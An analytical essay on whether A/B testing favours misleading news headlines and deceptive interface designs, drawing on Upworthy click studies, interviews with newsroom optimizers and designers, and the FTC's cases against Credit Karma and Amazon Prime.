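People can learn a house style from winning headlines, and spread it by copying them, only if the winners have something in common across stories. Jung and An (2026) provide a good test of whether they do in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*. They gave Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model with 8 billion parameters, pairs of Upworthy headlines for the same article, with the same image and opening text. In every pair, one headline had a significantly higher click-through rate. They left out the period with faulty randomization.

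When Jung and An asked the model which headline it would click as a reader, it picked the winner in 53.7% of 2,892 pairs, barely better than chance. After they trained the same model on click records from tests before October 2014, it picked the winner in 86.5% of those pairs, all of which came from later tests.

Training mattered more than model size. A trained model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored 83.2%, while Anthropic's far more powerful Claude Opus 5.5 scored 72.1% when simply asked which headline had won. Claude did only slightly better than a basic classifier that learned which words and two-word phrases tend to win, which scored 69.4%.

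These scores are for pairs with a clear winner. When the trained model had to pick the top scorer in every test, including near ties, it was right 46% of the time, with about four headlines to choose from. Since luck decides many near ties, no model could come close to 100%. All the tests come from one publisher, Upworthy, so the model may have learned the tastes of that site's readers.

Even so, much of what makes a headline win is in its wording and carries over to new stories. A writer who imitates winning headlines, or a language model that a company trains on this archive to write headlines, can therefore learn techniques that work, which could include false promises as well as honest ways to make a story interesting.

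The untrained 8B model differed most clearly from real readers on question marks. Headlines with a question mark tended to lose to rivals without one (a correlation of −0.17), but the model picked them more often. After Jung and An trained it on clicks, it tended to pick the rivals, as readers did. A publisher that replaced its tests with an off-the-shelf model of this kind would run more question headlines than its readers want.

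Jung and An describe the untrained model's answers as reflecting stated preferences, meaning what people say they like rather than what they click. This is doubtful for question marks. In an experiment by the Engaging News Project, a research group that studies online news, participants reacted more negatively to headlines phrased as questions than to traditional headlines or to headlines that withheld information in the "this is what happened" style. Upworthy's readers also clicked less on headlines with question marks, so the model's answers on this point matched neither stated preferences nor clicks.

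Question headlines are common in clickbait, so the result also shows that testing does not favor every clickbait technique, though it may favor a different one. In one pair that Jung and An use as an example, the losing headline named Batman, mentioned PTSD, ended with "What gives?" and got a click-through rate of 0.27%. The winning headline, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree," got 1.20%. It has no question mark, but it also hides which superhero the article is about, and one pair is not enough to tell which change mattered.

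### Forty million headlines

Headlines have changed in ways that resemble the Upworthy results. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) tracked about 40 million headlines from English-language outlets worldwide over two decades. Many, but not all, of the features that earlier studies had linked to success online became more common, including greater length and negativity. The shift appeared across countries, the political spectrum, and outlets of both high and low journalistic quality.

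The trend cannot show that A/B testing produced the shift, even though longer and more negative headlines won more clicks at Upworthy. Too many other things changed over the same period. Headlines moved from printed pages, where space is tight, to feeds and search results, where a headline often has to make sense by itself. The events in the news changed too. Editors could also copy a successful competitor without running any tests, as many did when Upworthy was at its peak. Nickl and colleagues suggest only that the shift "may indicate an adaptation" to the online environment.

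The tests from 398 platforms further weaken the case for A/B testing as a cause, at least of more negative headlines. If negative headlines do not get more clicks on average, then choosing headlines by clicks should not make them more negative on average. Testing could still have contributed indirectly if publishers copied the style of sites like Upworthy, where negative headlines did get more clicks, without checking whether it worked on their own readers. Better evidence would come from outlets that adopted testing in different years. If headlines at each outlet began to change soon after its own tests started, while those at comparable outlets did not, the case for testing as a cause would be much stronger.

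Robertson and colleagues found that click-through rates fell considerably over the period covered by the Upworthy archive, and suggest that the site's clickbait style worked best while it was new. That would fit the idea that readers learn to discount exaggerated promises. But Upworthy's audience and page layout were also changing, and a decline in clicks on all headlines does not show that readers had become harder to mislead.

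### Nobody has checked the headlines for accuracy

A headline's length, negativity, use of pronouns or dullness does not establish whether it is accurate. Learning whether tests favor misleading headlines would require comparing the winners and losers with the articles they promoted. No published study appears to have done this for truthfulness, or to have asked readers of the winning and losing versions whether the article disappointed them. The closest evidence is the suspicion of manipulation in the pooled study's experiments, but that concerns how a headline looks to someone who has not read the article.

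The archives confirm only one of the three conditions under which selection spreads misleading content. The score counted only clicks and left out harm to readers, though the company later changed its metric. It is not known how often the drafts misled people or whether the misleading ones got more clicks.

Researchers probably can't tell from the archive whether headlines left readers disappointed, because its only figures on reading time are daily averages for the whole site. Accuracy would be easier to study. Jung and An's data contain 7,820 pairs of headlines with a clear winner across the training and test periods. Raters who did not know which headline had won could read each article and judge which headline oversold it more. If that was the winner in 55% of the pairs where raters saw a difference, about 800 such pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the pattern at the usual 0.05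 threshold.

The main obstacle may be that the Upworthy Research Archive includes only the opening sentences of the articles. Its team searched Upworthy's site and the Internet Archive for missing material, such as images, but could supplement only some of the tests.

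## What journalists and designers say about testing

A headline archive shows which version won, but not whether an editor thought the winner oversold the story. Finding that out requires asking the people who run the tests. Hagar and Diakopoulos (2019) interviewed ten of them in August and September 2018 for *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing*. Nine worked for news organizations, ranging from traditional publishers to small blogs, and one worked for a company that sells testing tools. Five of the nine organizations had formal testing systems, three adjusted headlines by hand and watched the traffic, and one was still building a system.

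Most of the newsroom interviewees were what Hagar and Diakopoulos call "optimizers", staff who run the tests, interpret the results and persuade journalists to act on them, and none of the ten people interviewed was a reporter.

### How testing changed headlines

The optimizers wanted more traffic and believed that better headlines would bring it. They had learned rules from tests, such as including a telling quote or number, naming important people, and starting explanatory headlines with "how" or "why". These rules did not conflict between newsrooms. Once a newsroom had learned them, it had less reason to keep testing, and it could use old results to train junior writers. This supports the worked example's assumption that writers imitate past winners, and it means that a style can remain in use after the tests that favored it have ended.

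Headline styles also spread between publishers. Upworthy's co-founder Eli Pariser told Digiday in 2015 that the site's headlines began as an experiment to draw attention to videos about domestic violence and climate change, and that others then copied the formula.

Eight of the ten interviewees disliked clickbait, but they described it as a past trend that had ended in an audience backlash. They seldom considered that choosing headlines by clicks might encourage it. The one exception had heard from reporters who wrote "very clickbaity headlines so that they will win" and get their stories more views on the site. The test results would have shown that these headlines worked, but not that the reporters had written them as clickbait on purpose.

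The interviewees also treated every headline in a test as a fair representation of the story. Hagar and Diakopoulos give an example where that is doubtful, from the *New York Post*, which tested "Is watching porn harmful to your health?" against "This is what porn does to your brain". The question leaves open whether porn is harmful, while the statement presupposes that it affects the brain. If the evidence in the article was inconclusive, an editor who chose between them by clicks could have published the overstatement without noticing that the choice was partly about facts.

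### The editor's veto

The interviewees said that editors kept misleading headlines out of the tests. Optimizers could suggest alternatives, but editors could reject any headline that they considered inaccurate or that missed the point of the story. Editorial staff often decided whether to use the winning headline, too. The interviewees therefore had few ethical worries about choosing headlines by clicks.

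The veto helps, but the test still picks the most clickable of the headlines that editors approve, which may be one that barely passed. Suppose the editors in the worked example caught half of the overpromising drafts in every round and had honest ones written instead. About 14% of the first-round winners would then overpromise, rather than 26%. The share would still grow as writers imitated the winners, to 18% in the second round and 24% in the third, compared with 56% and 88% without a veto.

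Catching even half of misleading headlines might be difficult. In Rony's 2025 University of Maryland dissertation, *When News Headlines Go Wrong*, three researchers compared 60 headlines with their articles. Thirty-seven headlines were judged misleading by at least one researcher, but only 18 by all three. The researchers were looking for misleading headlines and had no deadline.

Test results can also make it harder for editors to object. One optimizer told Hagar and Diakopoulos that data was an "objective third party" in disagreements with journalists over how to present a story. Interviewees generally accepted that editors should judge accuracy, but they differed in how hard they were willing to push. One thought newspapers had confused caution with ethics and come to believe "it was ethical to almost be dull".

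In two of the newsrooms, the software selected the winner automatically. Staff at one of them reasoned that journalists had already exercised editorial judgment, because they had usually written the options. That reasoning has weakened since 2018. The Associated Press, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* now use AI to help produce headlines, according to *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism. If a model drafts the options and software picks the winner, nobody exercises editorial judgment unless someone reads the drafts critically before the test.

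### Whom journalists and readers blame

Rony's team also interviewed 12 journalists and 12 regular news readers. The journalists included senior editors and students with some professional experience. Before the interviews, each participant read four articles, two of which had misleading headlines, without being told which two.

Readers mostly held the news organizations responsible. "It shouldn't be on me to figure out if a headline is misleading," one said. Journalists accepted that accuracy was their job but were more inclined to put some of the blame on readers. Some wanted readers to be more skeptical, and one pointed out that people project their own assumptions onto headlines. Even a careful writer can't prevent every misreading, but a newsroom that tests headlines learns which wording attracts clicks, and readers see only one version without knowing the alternatives.

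The journalists often attributed misleading headlines to the pursuit of clicks and revenue. A journalism intern said the aim was "not necessarily to mislead, but to exaggerate facts so they're more outrageous". The difference is small, since people who exaggerate on purpose can usually foresee that readers will believe them. Others described less deliberate causes. A student journalist said that packing a headline with search terms can produce "word salad", in which every word fits the article but the headline doesn't convey the context.

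Rony concludes that misleading headlines often come from deliberate strategies rather than negligence. The interviews are weak evidence for this because participants were mostly explaining what others in the industry do. An experiment in the same dissertation also casts doubt on the idea that misleading headlines are commercially necessary. When 399 participants saw original and corrected headlines, the corrections could make headlines more credible and easier to interpret accurately without reducing engagement. Removing emotional language helped most. However, the experiment was not run on a live news site, so it did not measure how corrections would affect real traffic.

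### How testing may have helped dark patterns spread

Dark patterns are older than A/B testing. *Deceptive Patterns* (Silvennoinen, Havinen and colleagues, 2026) cites a history that traces them to three trends: deceptive retail practices, research on "nudges" (changes to how a choice is presented that influence what people choose), and growth hacking, which combines design, programming and marketing to win users quickly.

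Testing connects these trends because a designer who knows a psychological principle still has to work out what to put on the screen. Shoppers hurry when an offer is about to end, for example, but a designer who wants to exploit this with a fake countdown has to choose how many minutes it shows. The number has to be low enough that people hurry but not so low that they panic. An A/B test can find the most profitable number, which makes the planned deception more effective.

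Testing could also produce dark patterns that nobody planned. Suppose a search engine tries several sizes for the "Sponsored" label on its ads. A smaller label may win because more people mistake the ads for ordinary results, but the team sees only that clicks went up. Something similar may have happened at Google, which made its ads harder to distinguish when it changed their labels in 2020, then retreated after a public backlash. Outsiders could not see what the staff had measured or expected.

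The case that testing causes dark patterns therefore rests on a plausible mechanism, a historical sequence and a few suggestive episodes, but not on a count of how many dark patterns began as test winners. *Deception at Scale* (2025) describes deceptive design as "almost inevitable" when companies define success only by business outcomes. That is too strong as a general rule, because people can still notice a problem and object.

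A designer writing on the blog of the software company LogRocket describes putting the option to cancel a subscription in the account settings, rather than on the page for managing subscriptions, because it seemed less important. This unintentionally made cancelling much harder than subscribing. Supervisors spotted the problem in a review and fixed it. If the design had instead been chosen by an A/B test that measured how many subscribers stayed, the hidden option might well have won.

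### A notification for a feature that did not exist

In *The Role of A/B Testing in Enshittification*, the software developer Mert Bulan describes a case in which an objection failed. Bulan recalls working on an app that told people whether their parcels had shipped or were out for delivery. It had no live tracking, meaning a map that shows where a parcel is in real time. The growth team still put the words "live tracking" into the app's notifications and ran an A/B test, in which more people opened the app.

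The team also checked whether fewer people were enabling notifications, found no decrease, and considered the change a success. This guardrail metric was poorly suited to detecting the harm. As Bulan points out, people still wanted to know where their parcels were. Someone annoyed by the missing map had good reason to keep notifications on, because the notifications also carried the real delivery updates. A better check would have been whether people who opened the app looked for a map or complained that there wasn't one.

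Bulan told the team that what it was doing was wrong and would make the product worse. The team disagreed and pointed to its data, and Bulan had no numbers to counter with. The optimizer described the same shift in power but welcomed having an "objective third party." In the newsrooms, though, an editor could reject a false headline without proving that it would lose readers. Nobody in Bulan's account had that authority over the notification, so the objection that the feature did not exist had to be weighed against a rise in app openings.

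A person, not the test, wrote the false promise. If the writer knew that the app had no map and expected people to imagine one, the deception was planned. But the writer may have used "live tracking" loosely, to mean up-to-date delivery information, without thinking about how users would read it. The deception would then have been unplanned at first, and kept once the team understood Bulan's objection and left the wording in place. Bulan does not report what the writer was thinking, so "kept after notice" is the lowest degree of involvement that fits the account.

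That account comes from one side of a disagreement, and the team might remember the conversation differently. Bulan tells the story in an essay that argues against relying on A/B tests, and does not name the company, give the year, or say how much app openings rose.

### Does a dark pattern have to be intentional?

Researchers disagree about whether a case like this would count as a dark pattern if the writer had made an honest mistake. Baroni, Puska and Pereira (2026), in *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon*, distinguish deceptive patterns from "anti-patterns", bad designs that result from ignorance or inexperience. They say the main difference is that designers create deceptive patterns intentionally. *DECEPTICON* (2025), which studies how dark patterns affect AI agents that use websites, likewise calls intent "central to the definition".

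Researchers usually see only the interface, which makes intent hard to establish. *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?* (2024), which presents a method for detecting dark patterns automatically, warns in a footnote that finding one does not always mean the site's administrator intended it. An outside researcher who strictly applied a definition requiring intent could therefore classify very few interfaces as dark patterns.

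*A Critical Review on Designer Intent in Implementing Deceptive Patterns*, by Havinen, Silvennoinen and Mäenpää, examines four of the most cited articles in the field. All four describe deliberate deception, and three also allow for accidents or good intentions, but they offer little evidence about what designers were thinking. Havinen and colleagues also found a workshop description that said designers intentionally create dark patterns and cited three studies, none of which had investigated designers' intent.

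They extend the criticism to definitions that apply "regardless of" intent, because these often lack evidence too. This is less convincing. A definition based on effects doesn't depend on what designers had in mind, so it doesn't require evidence of their intent.

Havinen and colleagues also ask whom researchers mean by "the designer". The term could mean one person, a team, or anyone responsible for a design choice, including managers and clients. A/B testing can leave a company with an interface that works by misleading users, even if everyone involved can truthfully say they didn't mean to deceive them.

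Baroni and colleagues' definition would exclude such an interface from deceptive patterns, but the interface doesn't fit their description of an anti-pattern either. Anti-patterns are inefficient or counterproductive solutions, whereas this interface serves the company well. Havinen and colleagues worry that dropping intent would blur the line between deceptive patterns and bad design. The functional account of deception would still separate the two, since it counts a design as deceptive when the design survives because it misleads people. A confusing menu that loses sales is bad design, and an A/B test would tend to remove it.

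### What designers admit

Silvennoinen and colleagues anonymously surveyed 34 designers in Finland. Eleven said they had never used any of six kinds of deceptive pattern. The others had not necessarily deceived anyone, because some counted compulsory security updates or extra steps that prevent accidental deletion as deceptive patterns.

Some respondents described practices that mislead people, with varying degrees of awareness. One designer said it can be hard to know what users don't know, so a process meant to be smooth turns out "a bit sneaky after all". Another mentioned fees that appear only at the last step of checkout. A third used repeated prompts because competitors did, "even though it does feel like cheating".

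Several respondents blamed pressure from product owners or other stakeholders, which is plausible, but 23 of the 34 rated their own influence over design decisions at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. Half said their company had no policy on deceptive patterns, and only seven were sure it had one.

People in these jobs have an interest in describing their work as well-meant, and they sometimes describe their colleagues' work the same way. In a study summarized on the website Deceptive Patterns, Zhang-Kennedy and colleagues asked 23 practitioners about privacy dark patterns that other designers had created, and heard a range of sympathetic explanations. The optimizers Hagar and Diakopoulos interviewed also had an interest in presenting testing as harmless, since promoting it was part of their job. A critic such as Bulan has the opposite incentive, and hindsight can make an old warning seem clearer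 than it was.

Admissions that reflect badly on the speaker, such as the remark about cheating, are more credible than denials. But small groups of volunteers, some of them recruited through the researchers' own contacts, cannot show how common either is. Emails and test reports written at the time, like those regulators have obtained from some companies, are better evidence of what people knew, because nobody had yet asked them for an explanation.

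## Misleading interfaces in enforcement records

### Credit Karma's "pre-approved" offers

Credit Karma, an American company, helps its members monitor their credit scores and recommends credit cards to them. From February 2018 to April 2021, it told many members that they were "pre-approved" for particular offers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged in 2022 that these claims were false. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor's summary of the complaint, the FTC alleged that lenders had not pre-approved the members. For many of the offers, lenders refused almost a third of applicants.

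Refused applicants lost time, and the lender's "hard inquiry" into their credit records could also lower their credit scores. Credit Karma warned that approval was not certain, but the FTC described the warnings as "buried", and some of them put the odds of approval at 90%. Lenders actually refused nearly one applicant in three.

Credit Karma ran an A/B test comparing "pre-approved" with a version telling members they had "excellent" odds, and "pre-approved" got more clicks. The FTC argued that the company knew from this result that "pre-approved" gave people a false "certainty". In a post for businesses, the FTC also criticized Credit Karma for rejecting other ways to describe the offers.

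The test supports only part of that argument. It suggests that members took "pre-approved" to mean something stronger than "excellent" odds, although the phrase may also have won because it is short and familiar. But it would probably have won even if lenders really had pre-approved everyone, so the test alone could not show that the claim was false. For that, the company also had to know how often lenders refused people. It had good reason to know this, since it warned customer service staff in its training materials to expect questions from members whose "pre-approved" applications had failed.

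Credit Karma settled, so no court ruled on whether a test result can prove knowledge in this way. The order required the company to pay $3 million for affected consumers and to stop misrepresenting their chances of approval. The commissioners voted 4–0 to finalize it in January 2023, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *FTC Finalizes Order Requiring Credit Karma to Pay $3 Million* (2023). For five years, Credit Karma must also keep records of its A/B tests, surveys, interviews and similar research on the subject of the order. An investigator could use those records to see which more accurate wordings the company tried and dropped. But the company has to keep only the research it does, so it could comply without ever asking members what they think "pre-approved" means.

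If the FTC's account is right, the company at least kept the claim after notice, because it was still using it while customer service staff prepared for the complaints. The claim was planned if whoever chose the wording knew that no lender had approved these members and wanted them to believe that one had.

### Joining Amazon Prime by accident

The FTC's case against Amazon over Prime exposed more of what happened inside the company. Prime is a subscription for fast delivery, video and other services that costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) describes a page that interrupted shoppers on their way to the checkout. In 2018, the page had a large orange button labelled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" and a less prominent blue link for people who did not want "fast, free shipping". Pressing the button started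 a free trial of Prime, even if the shopper then abandoned the purchase, and the trial became a paid subscription unless the shopper cancelled. The price was in small print at the bottom of the page.

The FTC alleges that Amazon measured how often people joined Prime without meaning to. Between November 2018 and February 2019, the company surveyed customers who were cancelling, and some said they were leaving because they had never meant to sign up. In September 2020, Amazon staff estimated how many current subscribers were "unaware" that they had Prime. The public version of the complaint omits the percentages.

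A survey of people who cancel misses customers who have not noticed the charges, and it may include some who joined on purpose and later called it an accident. When the case came to trial in September 2025, the FTC's lawyer told the jury that Amazon had enrolled more than 35 million people without their consent, while Amazon's lawyer said that unintended sign-ups affected "a small portion of our customers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC's Prime Cancellation Claims Opens* (2025).

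### What happened when Amazon tried clearer screens

According to the FTC, a team at Amazon tested clearer sign-up pages on a small group of American shoppers in 2018. The team changed the button to "Start your 30-day FREE trial" and the link to "No Thanks", and moved the price and renewal terms out of the small print. Sign-ups fell. That September, executives from two divisions met to discuss how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent accidental ones.

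Amazon judged its Prime division largely by its number of subscribers, and its Shopping Design division partly by how many customer "frustrations" it eliminated. Shopping Design wanted the clearer pages but had no authority over the checkout, so it was in much the same position as Bulan with the "live tracking" notification. The Prime division ended the project.

Shopping Design then appealed to Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice president. In June 2019, he and other executives read in a memo that "customers sign up without knowing they did". Neil Lindsay, the executive in charge of Prime, raised the idea of making Prime as easy to decline as to join, and called this "scary". Grandinetti allegedly told the Prime division to improve the pages, but only "while not hurting signups".

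Staff in Amazon's Prime division raised some of the next objections in 2020. They wrote that the company had built up a "clarity debt" and that its approach had been short-sighted, because experiments compared sign-ups and paid members with those from the existing pages. This is a general problem with A/B tests, because once a misleading page is the control, a clearer page has to gain enough other sign-ups to replace the mistaken ones it prevents.

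Suppose that 1,000 shoppers see the old page, and 50 join on purpose and 10 by mistake. Another 1,000 see a clearer page, and 55 join on purpose and none by mistake. The clearer page loses the test because total sign-ups fall from 60 to 55, even though 10% more people joined on purpose. Nothing in the FTC's account suggests that Amazon's clearer pages won over more willing members. Amazon's drop in sign-ups also doesn't measure how many people the old page misled, because some shoppers may have understood the old page but been put off by a more prominent price on the new one.

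Lindsay agreed to try the changes, and in September 2020 Amazon introduced them across the United States. The new page had a proper "No thanks" button, a visible price, and a sign-up button that mentioned Prime or a free trial. By November, Prime was clearly going to miss its financial goals. In December, Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, the vice president who ran the subscription program, allegedly decided to restore the old version for good. A group of designers and researchers asked Ghani to reconsider urgently. In early 2021, a memo that both men approved argued against making sign-up much clearer at once because of the "shock to business performance".

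The FTC opened its investigation that March, and Amazon decided to make changes at or after a meeting in May. A former employee also testified at the trial that Amazon had made Prime clearer in response to the FTC's scrutiny (Yuan, 2025, *Amazon clarified Prime subscriptions after US FTC scrutiny, ex-researcher says*).

The FTC alleges that Amazon experimented with clearer pages in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021, and undid the changes each time. The details it has made public describe a test in 2018 and a nationwide launch in 2020, and say Amazon backed away from both. For 2019 and early 2021, however, they mainly describe executives deciding not to act.

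Employees also objected directly. One wrote to Ghani in July 2020 that an unknown $12.99 charge "could mean grocery money for a family". Reid Nelson, a former Amazon researcher, testified at the trial, and his messages showed that his team had repeatedly warned that the designs were misleading or confusing. In one message, he said that more transparent Prime pages would make Amazon's business goals very hard to reach. Amazon's lawyers replied that the company had spent more than $10 million fixing the kinds of problems his team found, according to Michigan Public's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. lawsuit* (2025).

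### What the judge decided

Most of this history is allegation, although the FTC supports many of its claims with quotations from Amazon's documents. Five days before the trial opened, Judge John Chun decided some questions by summary judgment, which a judge can grant when no reasonable jury could disagree. His *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025) left the central questions open.

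| Question | Decision of September 17, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Does the US law on online subscriptions cover Prime? | Yes |
| Did Amazon collect billing details before disclosing Prime's terms? | Yes, which broke that law |
| Did Amazon disclose the terms clearly and conspicuously? | For the jury |
| Did customers give informed consent? | For the jury |
| Was there a simple way to cancel? | For the jury |
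| Are Lindsay and Ghani personally liable for any violations by Amazon? | Yes |
| Is Grandinetti? | For the jury |

Chun found only one violation, and it concerned the order of the steps. Even a clear page would break the same rule if shoppers saw it only after entering their card details. Chun therefore did not find that the Prime pages misled anyone, and the case settled before the jury could decide.

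The judge's findings about the executives are more relevant to whether anyone knew about the problem. He held that Lindsay and Ghani had authority over the pages and had repeatedly received reports of customers' problems, and that Lindsay knew a change to the sign-up button had reduced the number of people enrolled without consent. He gave little weight to their testimony that they had not intended to break the law, because nothing else in the record supported it. But the legal test for personal liability also covers reckless indifference, so the ruling does not establish that either man wanted customers to be confused.

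Chun described conflicting evidence about what Amazon as a whole understood. Several employees testified that few customers joined by accident. But Amazon's surveys showed that many people who cancelled had signed up unintentionally, and one internal document called unintentional enrolment "an unspoken cancer".

The judge found a real dispute about Grandinetti's role. Grandinetti had given "guidance" on accidental sign-ups that employees understood they had to follow, but the Prime division did not report to him directly until 2021. The FTC's claim that he was the person who blocked clearer pages in 2019 therefore remains an allegation.

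### Cancelling, in Europe and the United States

The FTC also challenged the cancellation process, which Amazon's staff called "Iliad". According to an internal document, its goal was to improve Amazon's "ability to retain members who attempt to cancel their membership". Customers had to confirm their decision on three successive pages. The button they clicked on the first page, labelled "Cancel My Benefits" in one version, only took them to the next page.

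That label could easily mislead people. According to the FTC, the designers and researchers who lobbied Ghani found that some customers left partway through because they wrongly thought they had cancelled. In 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon changed the button to "Continue to Cancel", partly so that customers would not expect it to cancel immediately. It made the same change in the United States only in October 2022, at least nine months later. The account of these changes comes from the court's undisputed background, so it is firmer evidence that Amazon had notice of the problem than most of the allegations about sign-ups. It doesn't show why the American change took longer.

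Amazon's lawyer told the jury that cancelling took about 40 seconds before the company shortened the process in 2023, and 21 to 24 seconds afterwards, Bloomberg Government reported. If these figures are averages for completed cancellations, they leave out everyone who gave up or who stopped early because they thought they had succeeded. Chun cited evidence that many people who started cancelling and did not finish used no Prime benefits over the next 90 days. They probably hadn't been persuaded to stay, although some may have meant to keep Prime and not needed it during that time.

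### The settlement

Amazon, Lindsay and Ghani settled on September 25, 2025, in the first week of the trial. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million consumers.

The court's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) requires changes similar to those Amazon's staff had tested years earlier. Sign-up buttons must mention Prime, customers must have a clear way to decline, and sign-up pages must show the price and that the subscription renews. Customers must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join, and cancelling must not be difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming.

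The refunds use how often customers used Prime benefits as a proxy for whether they meant to join, because nobody can now check what each customer believed when they pressed the button. People who joined through one of the disputed pages between June 2019 and June 2025, and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period, qualify for an automatic refund of up to $51. Others can file a claim if they used no more than ten. This rule excludes people who joined by accident but often used the benefits, and it may give refunds to people who joined deliberately and then forgot about it.

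In the order, the defendants neither admit nor deny the FTC's allegations, except on points the order specifies. "Amazon and our executives have always followed the law," a spokesperson told Smith (2025), in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*. That claim conflicts with Chun's ruling on billing details. The FTC presented evidence that the pages were deceptive and Amazon denied that they were, but there was no verdict on that question.

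### Does either file contain an unplanned dark pattern?

Neither record shows a purely unplanned case. Amazon kept the Prime sign-up pages for years after learning of the problem, if the FTC's account is accurate, and the decision of December 2020 comes close to planning. The executives were already using a clearer page, knew that the earlier version led more people to join by accident, and brought that version back. They could reply that the clearer page may also have put off willing customers, and that they wanted those customers back. That reply would be more convincing if they had looked for a way to recover those customers without also signing people up by accident.

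The cancellation process was designed as an obstacle, since its stated purpose was to keep people who were trying to leave. It is less clear whether anyone also intended customers to think they had cancelled.

Both files contain more evidence of how misleading designs survived than of how they began. "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" could have started as an honest description of Prime's main benefit. It could then have won a test partly because shoppers thought they were choosing a delivery speed, without the team realizing it. That would be blind selection, as in the hotel example. The FTC alleges that Amazon regularly tested new designs for these pages, so this is possible, but the FTC's evidence mostly concerns later years, when the company already knew of complaints.

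### Why enforcement files contain so much guilty knowledge

The US settlements with Credit Karma and Amazon are poor evidence of how common each degree of involvement is, partly because regulators do not choose their cases at random. Documents showing that a company knew its design was misleading make a case easier to win, and some US civil penalties require proof that the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rules. Suppose that 80 out of every 100 misleading designs were unplanned, and that regulators were ten times as likely to pursue the other 20. Only about 29% of their cases would then be unplanned, and there would be about a 50% chance that two cases picked at random both involved a company that knew. Both settlements are therefore compatible with most misleading designs being unplanned.

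Time has a similar effect. A design that misleads people for only a month is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, and one that lasts for years gives staff more chances to notice the problem. If the chance that someone inside the company noticed and reported it were 30% a year, the chance of at least one report would be 66% after three years, roughly the length of the Credit Karma case. It would be 96% after nine years, the time between the first alleged Prime violations and the lawsuit. Outsiders can also alert the company. EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025) notes that EPIC, an American privacy group, and the Norwegian Consumer Council had drawn attention to the practices behind the case more than four years before the settlement. A company sued over a well-known design can seldom claim that nobody had told it about the problem.

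Regulators also choose which documents to quote. Amazon's lawyer called the FTC's selection "cherry-picked". The company also accused the agency of misinterpreting its internal efforts to understand and improve customers' experience, as Godoy and Catchpole reported in *Amazon anti-trust trial begins over 'duping' Prime members*. This objection has some force, because many of the memos that the FTC used against Amazon came from a program the company ran to find out what frustrated its customers. A competitor with equally confusing pages and no such program would have fewer damaging documents and might look innocent. However, the objection does not explain why Amazon restored the old page after reading the memos.

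Enforcement files also omit some of what companies knew, which biases the files in the opposite direction. According to the FTC, when a program manager at Amazon raised the Prime problem in an email chain, a vice president answered that it was "not appropriate to have this conversation over email". The agency also alleges that executives marked documents on the subject as legally privileged when they contained no legal advice. If other companies do the same more successfully, some designs that look unplanned from outside were kept after the company had been told of the problem.

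A random sample of test logs from many companies, including companies that haven't been accused of anything, would be better evidence of how often misleading designs win by accident. Researchers would need the winning variants, the losing variants and the customer complaints. The FTC's order requires Credit Karma to keep test records of this kind, but only on claims about credit approval, and only after the FTC already had a case against the company.

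## Does the law require proof that a designer meant to deceive?

In the United States and the European Union, regulators can usually order a company to stop misleading customers without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. The company's knowledge mainly affects what it has to pay. A screen chosen through an A/B test can therefore break the law from its first day, even if no one at the company has noticed that it misleads customers.

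### What US federal law counts as deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act, the main federal consumer protection law, prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Under the FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a claim, omission or practice must be "likely to mislead the consumer" to be deceptive. The FTC (2016) later restated the rest of the test, which requires that the consumer be acting reasonably and that the misleading point be material, meaning that it would probably affect what people do or decide about a product.

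Under this test, the legality of the hotel site's "Free cancellation" label depends on whether a reasonable guest would expect to be able to cancel on the last day, and whether that expectation would affect the booking. The copywriter's reason for cutting the deadline from the label is irrelevant.

The site's own A/B test could settle the second one. If the short label brought in more bookings than the version with the deadline, the site could hardly argue that the deadline did not matter to guests. As with Credit Karma's "pre-approved", that result alone would not show that guests misunderstood the label. To show that, the FTC would need complaints, a survey or a persuasive reading of the label's wording.

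Misleading news headlines are harder for the FTC to act against. Its 2016 statement on advertisements that look like other content is limited to commercial speech. A publisher's headline for its own story is usually editorial speech, which the US Constitution protects much more strongly than commercial speech. The FTC therefore probably could not have acted against an Upworthy headline that oversold its article.

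A practice can also be "unfair" without deceiving anyone. The statutory definition requires substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh, but it does not require intent. Several courts have held that charging people without their express informed consent is unfair, according to the FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026).

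### When the FTC has to prove knowledge

The FTC often has to prove more when it seeks money. In 2021, the Supreme Court restricted the agency's main way of getting it. Millar and Marshall explain in *FTC Resurrects Penalty Offense Authority as Possible Civil Penalty Vehicle* that this led the FTC to revive an old penalty power. What the agency must prove now depends on what it asks for and which law the company broke. ROSCA, in the table, is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, the online subscription law that the FTC used against Amazon.

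| What the FTC wants | What it must prove about knowledge |
|---|---|
| An order to stop a deceptive practice | Nothing |
| Refunds for a violation of ROSCA or an FTC rule | Nothing |
| Refunds for other deceptive practices | A reasonable person would have known that the practice was dishonest or fraudulent |
| Civil penalties for a violation of ROSCA or an FTC rule | The company knew, or the circumstances imply that it knew |
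| Civil penalties for a practice the FTC condemned in an earlier case against someone else | The company actually knew |

ROSCA requires online sellers of subscriptions to disclose the terms before taking billing details, get "express informed consent", and provide a simple way to stop the charges. These duties apply regardless of what the seller intended. But penalties for violating ROSCA come under the FTC Act, which requires "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". That knowledge must include the fact that a rule prohibited the practice, so knowing only that customers were confused may not be enough.

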